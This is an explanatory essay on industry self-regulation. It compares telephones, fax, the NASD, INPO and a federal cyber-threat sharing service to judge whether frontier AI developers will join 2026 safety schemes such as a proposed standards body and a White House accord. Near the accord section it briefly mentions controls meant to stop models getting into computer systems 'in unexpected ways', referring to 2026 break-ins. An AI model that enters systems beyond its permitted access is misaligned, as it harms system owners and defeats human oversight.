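The example of ten developers shows how a shared system could stall, but its numbers are invented, so older systems provide a more realistic test. A system held back mainly by a lack of members should keep growing once it has enough of them, while one held back mainly by free riding should struggle unless people lose something by staying out.

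The five systems compared here are the early American telephone, the fax machine, an association of securities dealers, a safety institute for nuclear plants, and a government service for sharing signs of cyberattacks. The first four grew large, but the government service lost two thirds of its participants in four years.

### Telephones that couldn't call each other

Bell's basic telephone patents had expired by 1894, and thousands of new companies soon entered the business. The United States had fewer than 300,000 telephones that year and about 13 million in 1920. For most of that time, Bell and its rivals, known as the independents, refused to connect their networks, so a Bell customer couldn't call an independent's customer, even across the street.

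These split networks were common. In *The Telephone War*, Milton Mueller (1989) found that from 1900 to 1915 at least 40% of the telephone exchanges in cities of more than 5,000 people had a local competitor. At their peak, from 1902 to 1907, the independents had about half the country's telephones. In 1914, a Bell customer in Louisville, Kentucky, could call nearby Jeffersontown but not Lanesville, which had only an independent exchange.

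Mueller argues that splitting customers between separate telephone networks sped up growth, even though it made each network less useful. Suppose a town has two telephone companies with 500 customers each, and one of them signs up the pharmacist. If the networks are separate, only 500 customers can call him, and the rival's customers have a reason to switch. Connecting the networks would let all 1,000 call him, so the rival would benefit as much as the company that recruited him. Because the companies refused to connect, neither could free ride on the other's recruiting, and both cut their prices and raced to extend their lines to more places.

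The split was also easier to tolerate because many independents began in small towns and farming areas that Bell had neglected, and most people wanted to reach only some of the other customers. In Mueller's simulations, a network grew when people called mainly within small groups, but not when everyone was equally likely to call everyone else. Shops and offices that needed to reach everybody could rent two telephones, one from each company.

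Mueller's evidence shows that a lack of interoperability didn't prevent rapid growth, but it's harder to show that the refusal to connect caused it. The end of Bell's patents brought in new companies and lower prices at the same time, and competing companies with connected networks might have grown just as fast. Odlyzko's *The history of communications and its implications for the Internet* (2000) found a similar pattern in the mail and other communication services, which people use more as quality improves and prices fall.

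Mueller limits his praise for separate networks to the years when only a minority of people had a telephone. As more people got one, customers, especially businesses that paid two bills, increasingly saw the split as a nuisance. Bell began to connect with some independents to reach the towns they served, and some independents joined Bell's network to get long-distance calls. The last competing local networks disappeared in 1924. Mueller thinks Bell won mainly because its customers could reach almost everyone within about 100 miles, and that its lines across the country mattered less.

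People with only one of the two services were worse off each time someone they wanted to call chose the other, which gave them a reason to switch or pay for both. The Picturephone had no rival network, so its customers didn't face this problem, and AT&T had no need to sign up people in downtown Pittsburgh before a competitor did.

### Fax machines and falling prices

By the early 1980s, fax manufacturers had accepted a common technical standard, so a machine from one company could send a page to a machine from another. The telephone companies had refused their customers that advantage. Fax machines also used ordinary telephone lines.

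Fax machines spread slowly at first. Economides and Himmelberg (1994) report in *Critical Mass and Network Evolution in Telecommunications* that Americans had fewer than a million in 1983. The average price fell from more than $2,000 in the early 1980s to about $500 by 1985 and $250 by 1987. Sales more than doubled in 1987 and again in 1988.

The paper reports more than 10 million machines in use by 1991, but about 7.6 million in 1992. It doesn't explain the difference, although the lower figure may exclude machines that had worn out. By either figure, the number had grown at least sevenfold in less than ten years.

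Economides and Himmelberg define critical mass a little differently than Rohlfs's theory does, as the smallest network that could last at any price. While machines are too expensive, nobody buys one. Once the price falls far enough, the market jumps from nothing to a substantial size and then grows more gradually. They found that this minimum size is the same whether one company sells the product or many do, at least if every customer pays the same price.

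They then asked whether falling prices alone could explain the boom. Prices had dropped fastest before sales took off in 1987. This may be partly because customers were waiting for a better deal. Suppose a machine costs $1,000 today and will cost $500 next year. A company that buys now pays $500 more than if it waited, and it loses the use of $1,000 for a year, which is worth $200 at the 20% rate the paper assumes. Having the machine a year sooner therefore costs $700. Once the price has settled at $250, it costs only $50.

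Economides and Himmelberg allowed for this waiting and for differences in income, and still found that sales depended strongly on how many machines were already in use. But the size of the effect is hard to believe. Taken literally, their main estimates imply that doubling the number of fax machines made each one between 12 and 70 times as valuable to the same user. They called the estimates "somewhat troubling" and got a smaller effect from another version of the model. They also had only about 15 years of data, and prices fell as the network grew, which made it difficult to separate the two influences.

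The study can't show how fax overcame the start-up problem, because its model assumes that customers will reach the largest network possible at each price. Many of the first buyers probably started with a pair of machines, as some early telephone users did. Cabral and Leite (1992) estimated that telex, an older network for typed messages, had a critical mass in Portugal of about 20% of its 1987 user count, though they acknowledged that better machines and foreign trade might also explain its growth.

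Companies without a fax machine could still send letters, but going without one probably became a bigger disadvantage as their customers and suppliers came to expect a fax number. By then, a machine was cheap. The Picturephone never became cheap or expected in this way. It cost $160 a month, so a year of service cost nearly as much as buying an early fax machine, even before adjusting for inflation.

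### A discount for securities dealers who joined

Telephones and fax machines become more useful as more people have them, but the same may not be true of an association that polices its own industry. In 1938, the Maloney Act gave American securities dealers a reason to join such an association.

The Act let dealers who traded outside the stock exchanges form associations to regulate themselves, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). One such association, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), registered in 1939. In 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to become the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a self-regulatory organization, an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members, and AI companies now want to copy it.

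Joining the NASD was voluntary, but according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience*, the Act let members trade with each other at wholesale prices while non-members had to pay retail. Suppose the public could buy a new share for $20 and members could buy it from each other for $19.50. A member who sold 10,000 of these shares to the public would make $5,000, while a non-member who had to buy them at $20 would make nothing.

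The discount mattered more as the association grew. A dealer who stayed out lost the discount on about a third of its purchases if a third of the firms it bought from were members, and on nearly all of its purchases if nine tenths were. The rule therefore gave the association a network effect that conduct rules alone wouldn't have created.

A similar rule would turn free riding in the ten-developer example into a coordination problem. If each member could impose a loss of 1 on every outsider, joining would become worthwhile once six others had joined, even if outsiders still received the whole shared benefit. The first few members would still need another reason to join, which for the dealers may have been the prospect of direct regulation by the SEC.

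The discount also let the association enforce its rules, because it could expel a dealer that broke them, and the dealer would then have to pay retail prices. By contrast, a developer that leaves a voluntary testing scheme can keep selling its model on the same terms.

The dealers needed the government's help to charge outsiders more, because competitors who agreed to do this on their own would have risked an antitrust case. The SEC Historical Society describes the arrangement as "government-sanctioned cartelization." It gave dealers a strong reason to join, but it could also have protected them from honest competitors.

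The association started with no members in 1939, but pressure to join left most dealers with little practical choice long before the law required it. The SEC directly supervised those that still stayed out. In 1983, Congress made membership compulsory for nearly all dealers that did business with the public. By 1985, virtually all of those dealers were members, according to *A Practitioner's Guide for Entrance to Nasd Membership*. That description came after the law changed, so it doesn't show how many would have joined for the discount alone.

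Dealers also couldn't choose an association with weaker rules. The Maloney Act allowed more than one association, but according to the SEC Historical Society, the NASD was the only one to register under the relevant section until 2001. If several associations had offered the same discount, they might have competed for members by weakening their rules.

### Nuclear operators and their insurer

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, American electricity companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards for running nuclear plants and check whether its members met them. Within about a year, every company that ran a commercial nuclear plant in the United States had joined, and all of them still belong.

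This happened too quickly to be the gradual growth that a critical mass would produce. The accident had shown each company that a mistake at another company's plant could turn the public against its own. A presidential commission had also called on the industry to set and police its own standards, and the companies could expect stricter government rules if they did nothing.

Despite the shared danger, a company could have left the safety work to the others, but insurance made that much harder. The companies own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its members to belong to INPO. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires operators to carry more than $1 billion of insurance to clean up after an accident. A company that left INPO would have had trouble meeting that legal requirement.

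The insurer's rule probably did more to keep companies in than to recruit them, since they joined so soon after the accident. The insurer had a stronger reason to care about safety than most of the AI insurers described earlier, because the operators owned it and would share the cost of an accident at any member's plant.

INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other companies, who watch the operators at work and look for weaknesses. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It doesn't publish the ratings, but the heads of the member companies see how their plants compare, and the insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums. A bad rating can embarrass an executive in front of his peers and cost his company money.

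Confidentiality makes it easier for staff to admit mistakes, and INPO sends members the lessons from problems at one another's plants. In 1992, a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could refuse to release reports that INPO had voluntarily given it. The ruling protected this exchange but made it harder for people living near a plant to find out what had gone wrong there.

Peer pressure had limits too. INPO criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without enough improvement. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's management was to blame, and the top executives soon left. INPO's criticism seems to have had much more effect once the regulator had closed the plant.

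The chemical industry's experience suggests that nuclear operators were unusually well suited to self-regulation. Chemical companies set up a program called Responsible Care, with codes for handling dangerous substances, but plants in the program released 15.9% more toxic pollution than similar plants outside it. There were more chemical companies than nuclear operators, and they varied more, so some had less to gain from improving and found it easier to benefit from the program's reputation without doing the work.

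Like the nuclear operators, frontier developers are few and share the blame for one another's accidents, but they compete more directly. Most electricity companies in 1979 had a monopoly in their own area, so they could help another company run its reactor safely without losing customers. An AI developer that shares a useful safety method may be helping a rival release a better product.

### Sharing signs of cyberattacks

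The American government's service for sharing cyber threat indicators had many of the features that people recommend for AI incident reporting. An indicator is a sign of an attack, such as an internet address that hackers are using. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched the service, called Automated Indicator Sharing, in 2016, after Congress passed a 2015 law to encourage such sharing. Participation is free and voluntary, the records follow a common format, and the law protects companies from liability when they share information in the approved way.

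*CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) includes figures that show how the service grew and then shrank. The report comes from the Office of Inspector General, the watchdog for the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA.

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 104 | Not given |
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
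| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The service had one more participant in 2024 than when it began. If 304 participants had been above its critical mass, it should have kept growing. That may have been too few, but the service's basic problem was that too little of the information was useful, and gaining members hadn't solved that.

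The DHS Office of Inspector General's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020) found that only a limited number of participants contributed indicators. The others could receive information without sending any, so free riding was possible inside the service as well as outside it.

Quality remained a problem even when membership was at its highest. Participants said most indicators lacked the context needed to act on them, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022). A suspicious internet address, for instance, is much more useful with an explanation of who is using it and how. The inspector general blamed the service's limited features, too few staff and some outside factors. CISA also couldn't prove that its indicator counts were accurate,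 so the totals for 2019 and 2020 may be inaccurate.

Organizations that left could still get the same indicators through a sharing center for their industry or a commercial security product connected to the service, so they lost little by leaving. Some may have switched to one of these, in which case use of the indicators fell less than membership did.

The inspector general put more weight on poor recruitment. The 2024 review partly blamed the decline on CISA's lack of a plan to recruit and keep organizations that supplied data, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The lack of a plan helps explain why few new organizations joined, but it explains less well why so many existing participants left a free service.

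Volume collapsed because one federal agency, which had been supplying about 9 million indicators, stopped in 2022. According to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*, the agency had unspecified security concerns. The recovery in 2024 also depended on a single contributor, a private cybersecurity platform that joined that March. It supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal one. Without its more than 8 million indicators, the year's total would have been at most about 2.3 million.

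The number of participants is therefore a poor guide to how much information a sharing system produces. One large contributor can matter more than a hundred small ones, particularly if, like this platform, it passes on data from many customers. For AI incidents, two or three developers with good records might supply most of the useful reports. The system could then lose most of its information when one of them leaves.

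Legal protection wasn't enough to keep participants, since the law was in force throughout the decline. It may still have encouraged those who stayed to share more, and CISA officials expected less information if the law expired. The law has since lapsed and received short renewals, and is due to expire again on December 11, 2026. Business groups want Congress to extend it for ten years (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

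A requirement without a penalty didn't work well either. A 2016 White House memorandum required federal agencies to take part in the service, yet the number connected fell from 52 in 2020 to 18 in 2024. Some agencies could still receive its data through another government service.

The participants who remained may have been satisfied. The inspector general asked 135 of them about the service, and the ten that replied, all private organizations, found it useful, though they were probably among the most interested. The service cost about $1 million a month to run, or about $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024.

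The government and companies kept sharing threat information despite the decline. The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) found that sharing had improved overall in 2023 and 2024. Agencies also used email, websites, briefings and other automated systems, which may have met some users' needs better. That would be another reason to leave a service that offered them little extra.

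### What staying out cost

The table compares the five systems. The starting and later figures count telephones or machines in the first two rows and members or participants in the others.

| System | Start | Later | What changed the incentive to join | Were outsiders worse off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American telephones | Fewer than 300,000 in 1894 | About 13 million in 1920 | Rival companies cut prices and raced to reach more people | Yes, they couldn't call people on the other network |
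| Fax machines | Fewer than 1 million in 1983 | Between 7 and 11 million in the early 1990s | Prices fell and all machines used one standard | Probably, once business contacts expected a fax number |
| NASD | None before 1939 | Virtually all dealers serving the public by 1985 | Discounts for members, then a law in 1983 | Yes, they paid retail prices |
| INPO | None before late 1979 | Every American nuclear operator within about a year | A serious accident, then pressure from the insurer and regulator | Yes, they would have had trouble getting insurance |
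| Automated Indicator Sharing | 104 in 2016 | 105 in 2024, after a peak of 304 | Free access and legal protection, but much of the information was of little use | Hardly, because they could get the data elsewhere |

In all four systems that grew, people had something to lose by staying out. People without a telephone or fax machine missed calls or messages. For securities dealers and nuclear operators, somebody had to create the loss, by giving members a discount or making membership a condition of insurance. Leaving the cyber service brought neither kind of loss, and most of its participants left.

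AI safety standards seem closer to the last three cases, because a developer loses little from the network itself by staying out. The NASD's history suggests that a benefit reserved for members could persuade many developers to join before a law requires everyone to. That benefit would also give members some power to shut out competitors.

These five cases were chosen for contrast, so other systems might not fit the pattern. Several causes also changed at once in each case, especially for INPO, where the accident, the insurer and the regulator all pushed in the same direction. The best evidence against the pattern would be a voluntary system that kept most of its industry for years, even though outsiders received the same benefits and faced no pressure to join.

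## Who has joined the 2026 schemes and who has to

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI began planning a joint body to set safety standards, but it doesn't seem to have opened yet. The three also signed a safety accord at the White House with Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. These six look like most of the companies a shared standard would need, but the accord lets each company choose its own standard, so signing it doesn't mean they share one.

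### The plan for a standards authority

On July 14, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led body for frontier AI standards that would test the most powerful models before release. According to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), he wanted to model it on FINRA, the self-regulatory organization for securities dealers, rather than create a new federal agency. He expected industry to provide most of the money because the tests would need expensive experts and a lot of computing power.

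OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working on an AI standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The talks had begun before September 12, when Dario Amodei publicly called for developers to coordinate on testing and auditing (The Information, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026).

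The three companies hoped to launch the group, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. In 李's account, which is the fullest, SAFA would support outside tests before a model's release, write rules for reporting incidents, and set qualifications for auditors. It would also spell out how developers should carry out their existing safety promises. The working group hadn't decided whether SAFA would run tests itself. CAISI, the federal testing body, already runs some, but part of the group doubted that CAISI had enough resources.

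There was no public sign by early December that SAFA had launched, so it had three planners but no members. The planners had considered several people to lead it, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, but hadn't yet contacted all of them. They also hadn't settled who could join or, as Stan notes, what SAFA could do to a member that broke its rules. SAFA would decide which models are powerful enough to need an assessment. Meta and many open-weight developers weren't expected to be in the first round.

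The White House had reportedly told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. If each company was only waiting for the other two, their talks should have ended the wait, because each now knows the others are interested. A long delay in 2027 would suggest that something else was holding them back, such as a disagreement over the tests or the cost.

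### The White House accord

Trump and leaders of the six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. Some reports call it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. SpaceX is one of the six because it now owns xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer.

Zuckerberg drafted the accord, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The idea came from a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped gather support. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the executives agreed to the text, but neither company signed.

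The one-page accord commits each company to four things: putting "robust internal controls" on its models, giving its own oversight staff enough authority, having an independent auditor check whether the controls work, and setting up a board committee to read the auditors' reports. The companies were already doing some of this or had promised to (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), so signing required little change from them.

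Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding," but that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The accord's text leaves room for Congress to turn the commitments into law later.

It also had no dates until December 3, when the six companies met with the White House's AI task force. Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, used to run the SEC, which supervises FINRA. The table shows the deadlines listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

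| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

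All of this is still voluntary. The controls should, among other things, keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways," according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Such controls would address break-ins like those of 2026.

The published commitments don't name an audit standard or require the six companies to use the same one. They also don't specify when an audit must be finished, how much the auditor may see, what counts as passing, or what the public will learn. One company could hire an accounting firm to check that managers followed the company's written policies, while another hired specialists to attack its models for three months. Both would meet the deadline, but nobody could compare the results.

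The timing makes a common standard harder to reach. The companies have to hire auditors by the end of December, but SAFA may not exist until 2027, so it can't yet tell them which auditors are qualified. They could make this easier by signing short contracts or including a clause that moves the audit to common criteria once SAFA publishes them.

### Who is in and who is out

Earlier pledges give some idea of who tends to stay out. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish how they would handle severe risks from their models. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which followed in the summer of 2025, is far more detailed.

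| Developer | SAFA | White House accord | EU code, as of summer 2025 | Seoul pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Planning it | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Meta | Not expected in the first round | Signed | Refused | Signed |
| xAI | Not among the planners | Signed, through SpaceX | Signed only the safety and security chapter | Signed |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Not among the planners | Attended but didn't sign | Signed | Signed |
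| Chinese developers | Not among the planners | None signed | No leading developer signed | Zhipu AI signed |

Meta seems to care more about a scheme's terms than about how many others have joined. It refused to sign the EU code, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the law required. It didn't change its mind that summer when Google, Microsoft and others signed, though their signatures should have helped if a lack of other members had been holding it back. It did sign the Seoul pledge and the White House accord, which leave most of the details to each company.

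Microsoft and Amazon did the opposite, signing the demanding European code and then not signing a one-page accord that asks for much less. Their reasons aren't clear. A count of the accord's signatories would include Meta but not Microsoft, although Microsoft has accepted more detailed safety duties.

A scheme's size can be just as misleading. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which has no connection to SAFA, began in late July with about 40 companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft. A few days later it had more than 120 members and had proposed security guidelines called SAFE, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). That is 20 times as many members as the accord has signatories, but most of them presumably don't train frontier models, while all three of SAFA's planners do.

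Trump set up a separate, voluntary federal review of models before release with an executive order on June 2 (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had agreed to take part by early August. These companies could go through federal review and hire their own auditors under the accord, but still share no audit standard.

Chinese developers are outside all the American schemes. How much their absence matters depends on what the standard is for. In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump said he hadn't wanted to do anything with China "because we're leading."

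### When one outsider matters

Some standards work once most developers have joined, but others fail if one leading developer stays out. Suppose each of ten developers has a 90% chance of joining, regardless of what the others do. The chance that at least seven join is then about 99%, but the chance that all ten join is only about 35%.

Common tests, incident reports and audits can be useful even if one developer refuses to take part, but a single holdout can undermine a rule against releasing dangerous models. Suppose a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and nine developers agree to keep such models private. If a tenth lets anyone download one, a criminal will use that one. The nine will have delayed the danger by however long the tenth took to catch up, but they won't have gained much if it was only a few months behind. A single open-weight developer in China could therefore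 matter more for this rule than 100 smaller companies that signed it.

Accidents fall in between. Suppose that each of ten developers has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year, and that adopting an audit standard halves that chance. The table shows the chance of at least one accident in the industry that year. In the last column, one of the ten is more careless and starts with a 10% chance.

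| Who adopts the standard | All ten equally careful | One much more careless |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 18.3% | 25.0% |
| Nine developers, without the careless one | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| All ten | 9.6% | 13.2% |

If the developers are equally careful, getting the tenth to join hardly lowers the risk, but if the tenth is the careless one, it lowers the risk by 4.6 percentage points, nearly two thirds as much as the other nine did together. Careless developers may also be the most likely to stay out, since they would have to change the most. A scheme could therefore sign up nine out of ten developers and still lack the one that most needed to join.

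### An experiment in which the lowest effort counts

In an experiment published in 1990, the economists John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil studied how people behave when one person can spoil the result for everyone. They put students in groups of 14 to 16. In each round, every student privately chose a number from 1 to 7, which stood for effort. Each then earned, in dollars:

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (own number)

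If everyone chose 7, each student earned $1.30. If everyone chose 1, each earned $0.70. A student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. Once the whole group had settled on a number, a student who switched alone earned less, so every number from 1 to 7 was stable. Everyone earned the most when they all chose 7, but 1 was the safest choice.

The 107 students played ten rounds in seven groups. In the first round, 31% of them chose 7 and 2% chose 1. But one low choice was enough to lower everyone's earnings, and no group's lowest number was above 4. From the fourth round on, the lowest number in every group was 1. By the tenth round, 72% of the students were choosing 1.

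The researchers then made effort free, so choosing a high number no longer carried a risk, and nearly everyone chose 7. When they brought back the cost, the groups soon fell to 1 again. Pairs did much better than the groups. Most pairs reached 7 and stayed there when the same two students played together every round, but the results were mixed when the researchers kept changing the partners.

The results are encouraging in one way, because frontier developers are few and deal with the same rivals for years, so they may behave more like the fixed pairs than the large groups. But the experiment had no groups of 3 to 13 people, so it can't show how six companies would do.

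The students were also in a worse position than developers to reach an agreement. They couldn't talk to each other, and after each round they learned only the lowest number, not who had chosen it. Developers can talk, and an auditor could tell them which company had cut corners.

However, the students had no reason to cheat, because a student who chose 1 while the rest chose 7 would have earned $0.70 instead of $1.30. A developer, though, might take its rivals' customers by releasing a dangerous model while they hold back. Those rivals would then face free riding as well as the risk of relying on one another, and talking alone wouldn't solve that.

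The six companies' willingness to sign an accord that requires little of them is weak evidence that they would keep a more demanding one. The students had just seen everyone cooperate in the free rounds, but this didn't keep them at 7 once effort was expensive. The accord, which Zuckerberg called "a start," may still help companies get used to making promises together.

### What competitors may legally agree

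Two days before OpenAI confirmed the talks about SAFA, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He objected mainly to who gets to write the rules, but his accusation also raises the question of whether the plan is legal under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law.

Courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices or restrict output outright, but they weigh the benefits and harms of a joint standard. Felstead applies this distinction to four versions of a coordinated pause that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. In each version, developers stop work on certain models after a model fails a test for dangerous abilities.

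| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Contract | Developers promise one another to pause | High, because it looks like an agreement to restrict output |
| Shared auditor | Each developer hires the same auditor and promises to pause if any developer's model fails | Uncertain, though objective tests and an independent auditor would help |
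| Law | The government requires the pause | None |

The White House accord is closest to the voluntary version. Each company can hire its own auditor, and none has to stop work because a rival's model failed. SAFA's plans for common tests and auditor qualifications would probably get the more lenient treatment. A SAFA rule that barred every member from releasing a model after one member failed would be much riskier.

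Good intentions wouldn't protect some agreements at all. Felstead gives the example of two developers that agree on a minimum price for their safest models to fund safety research. A court could treat that as ordinary price fixing.

The White House's support doesn't remove the risk either. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission can enforce the federal antitrust laws, but state attorneys general can too, and private companies and individuals bring most of the cases. A developer that SAFA shut out could sue even if the president supported the scheme. An exemption from Congress would be safer than relying on that support.

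Antitrust law is therefore a bigger obstacle to a joint promise to hold back dangerous models than to a common test. A test can be useful with a few members, but the promise may need every leading developer. Without a joint promise, each company would have to hold back alone and hope that the others did too, much like the students who couldn't talk. A standard for holding back models probably needs a law, or at least an explicit exemption from antitrust rules.

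### Signs of real adoption in 2027

The deadlines will soon make it easier to tell whether the six companies are changing what they do. The table lists the signs that seem most useful.

| What to watch | Sign of real adoption | Sign of signatures only |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors, due December 31 | Companies name them and publish what they may examine | Companies say only that they have hired someone |
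| Internal standards, due January 31 | Two or more companies adopt the same written criteria | Each company keeps its own criteria private |
| First audit reports | An auditor finds a serious fault and the developer delays or changes a model | No reports appear by the end of 2027 |
| SAFA's rules | A member that breaks them loses something it values | SAFA has no penalties or hasn't launched by the middle of the year |
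| Companies now outside | Some join after the terms become stricter | They join only after the terms become weaker |

Audit reports will be the hardest of these to interpret. If all six companies pass, their models may be safe or their auditors may be lenient. Two companies could check this fairly cheaply by each having the other's auditor repeat one part of its audit. If the second auditor found faults the first had missed, a clean report from the first would mean much less.

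New members could also show whether companies had been waiting for others to join. Suppose Microsoft and Amazon stay out of SAFA when it opens but join a few months later on the same terms, with no new law or customer pressure. That would be good evidence of a critical mass, since the main change would be that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already members. If they joined only after big customers began asking for SAFA's tests, customer demand would be the more likely reason.
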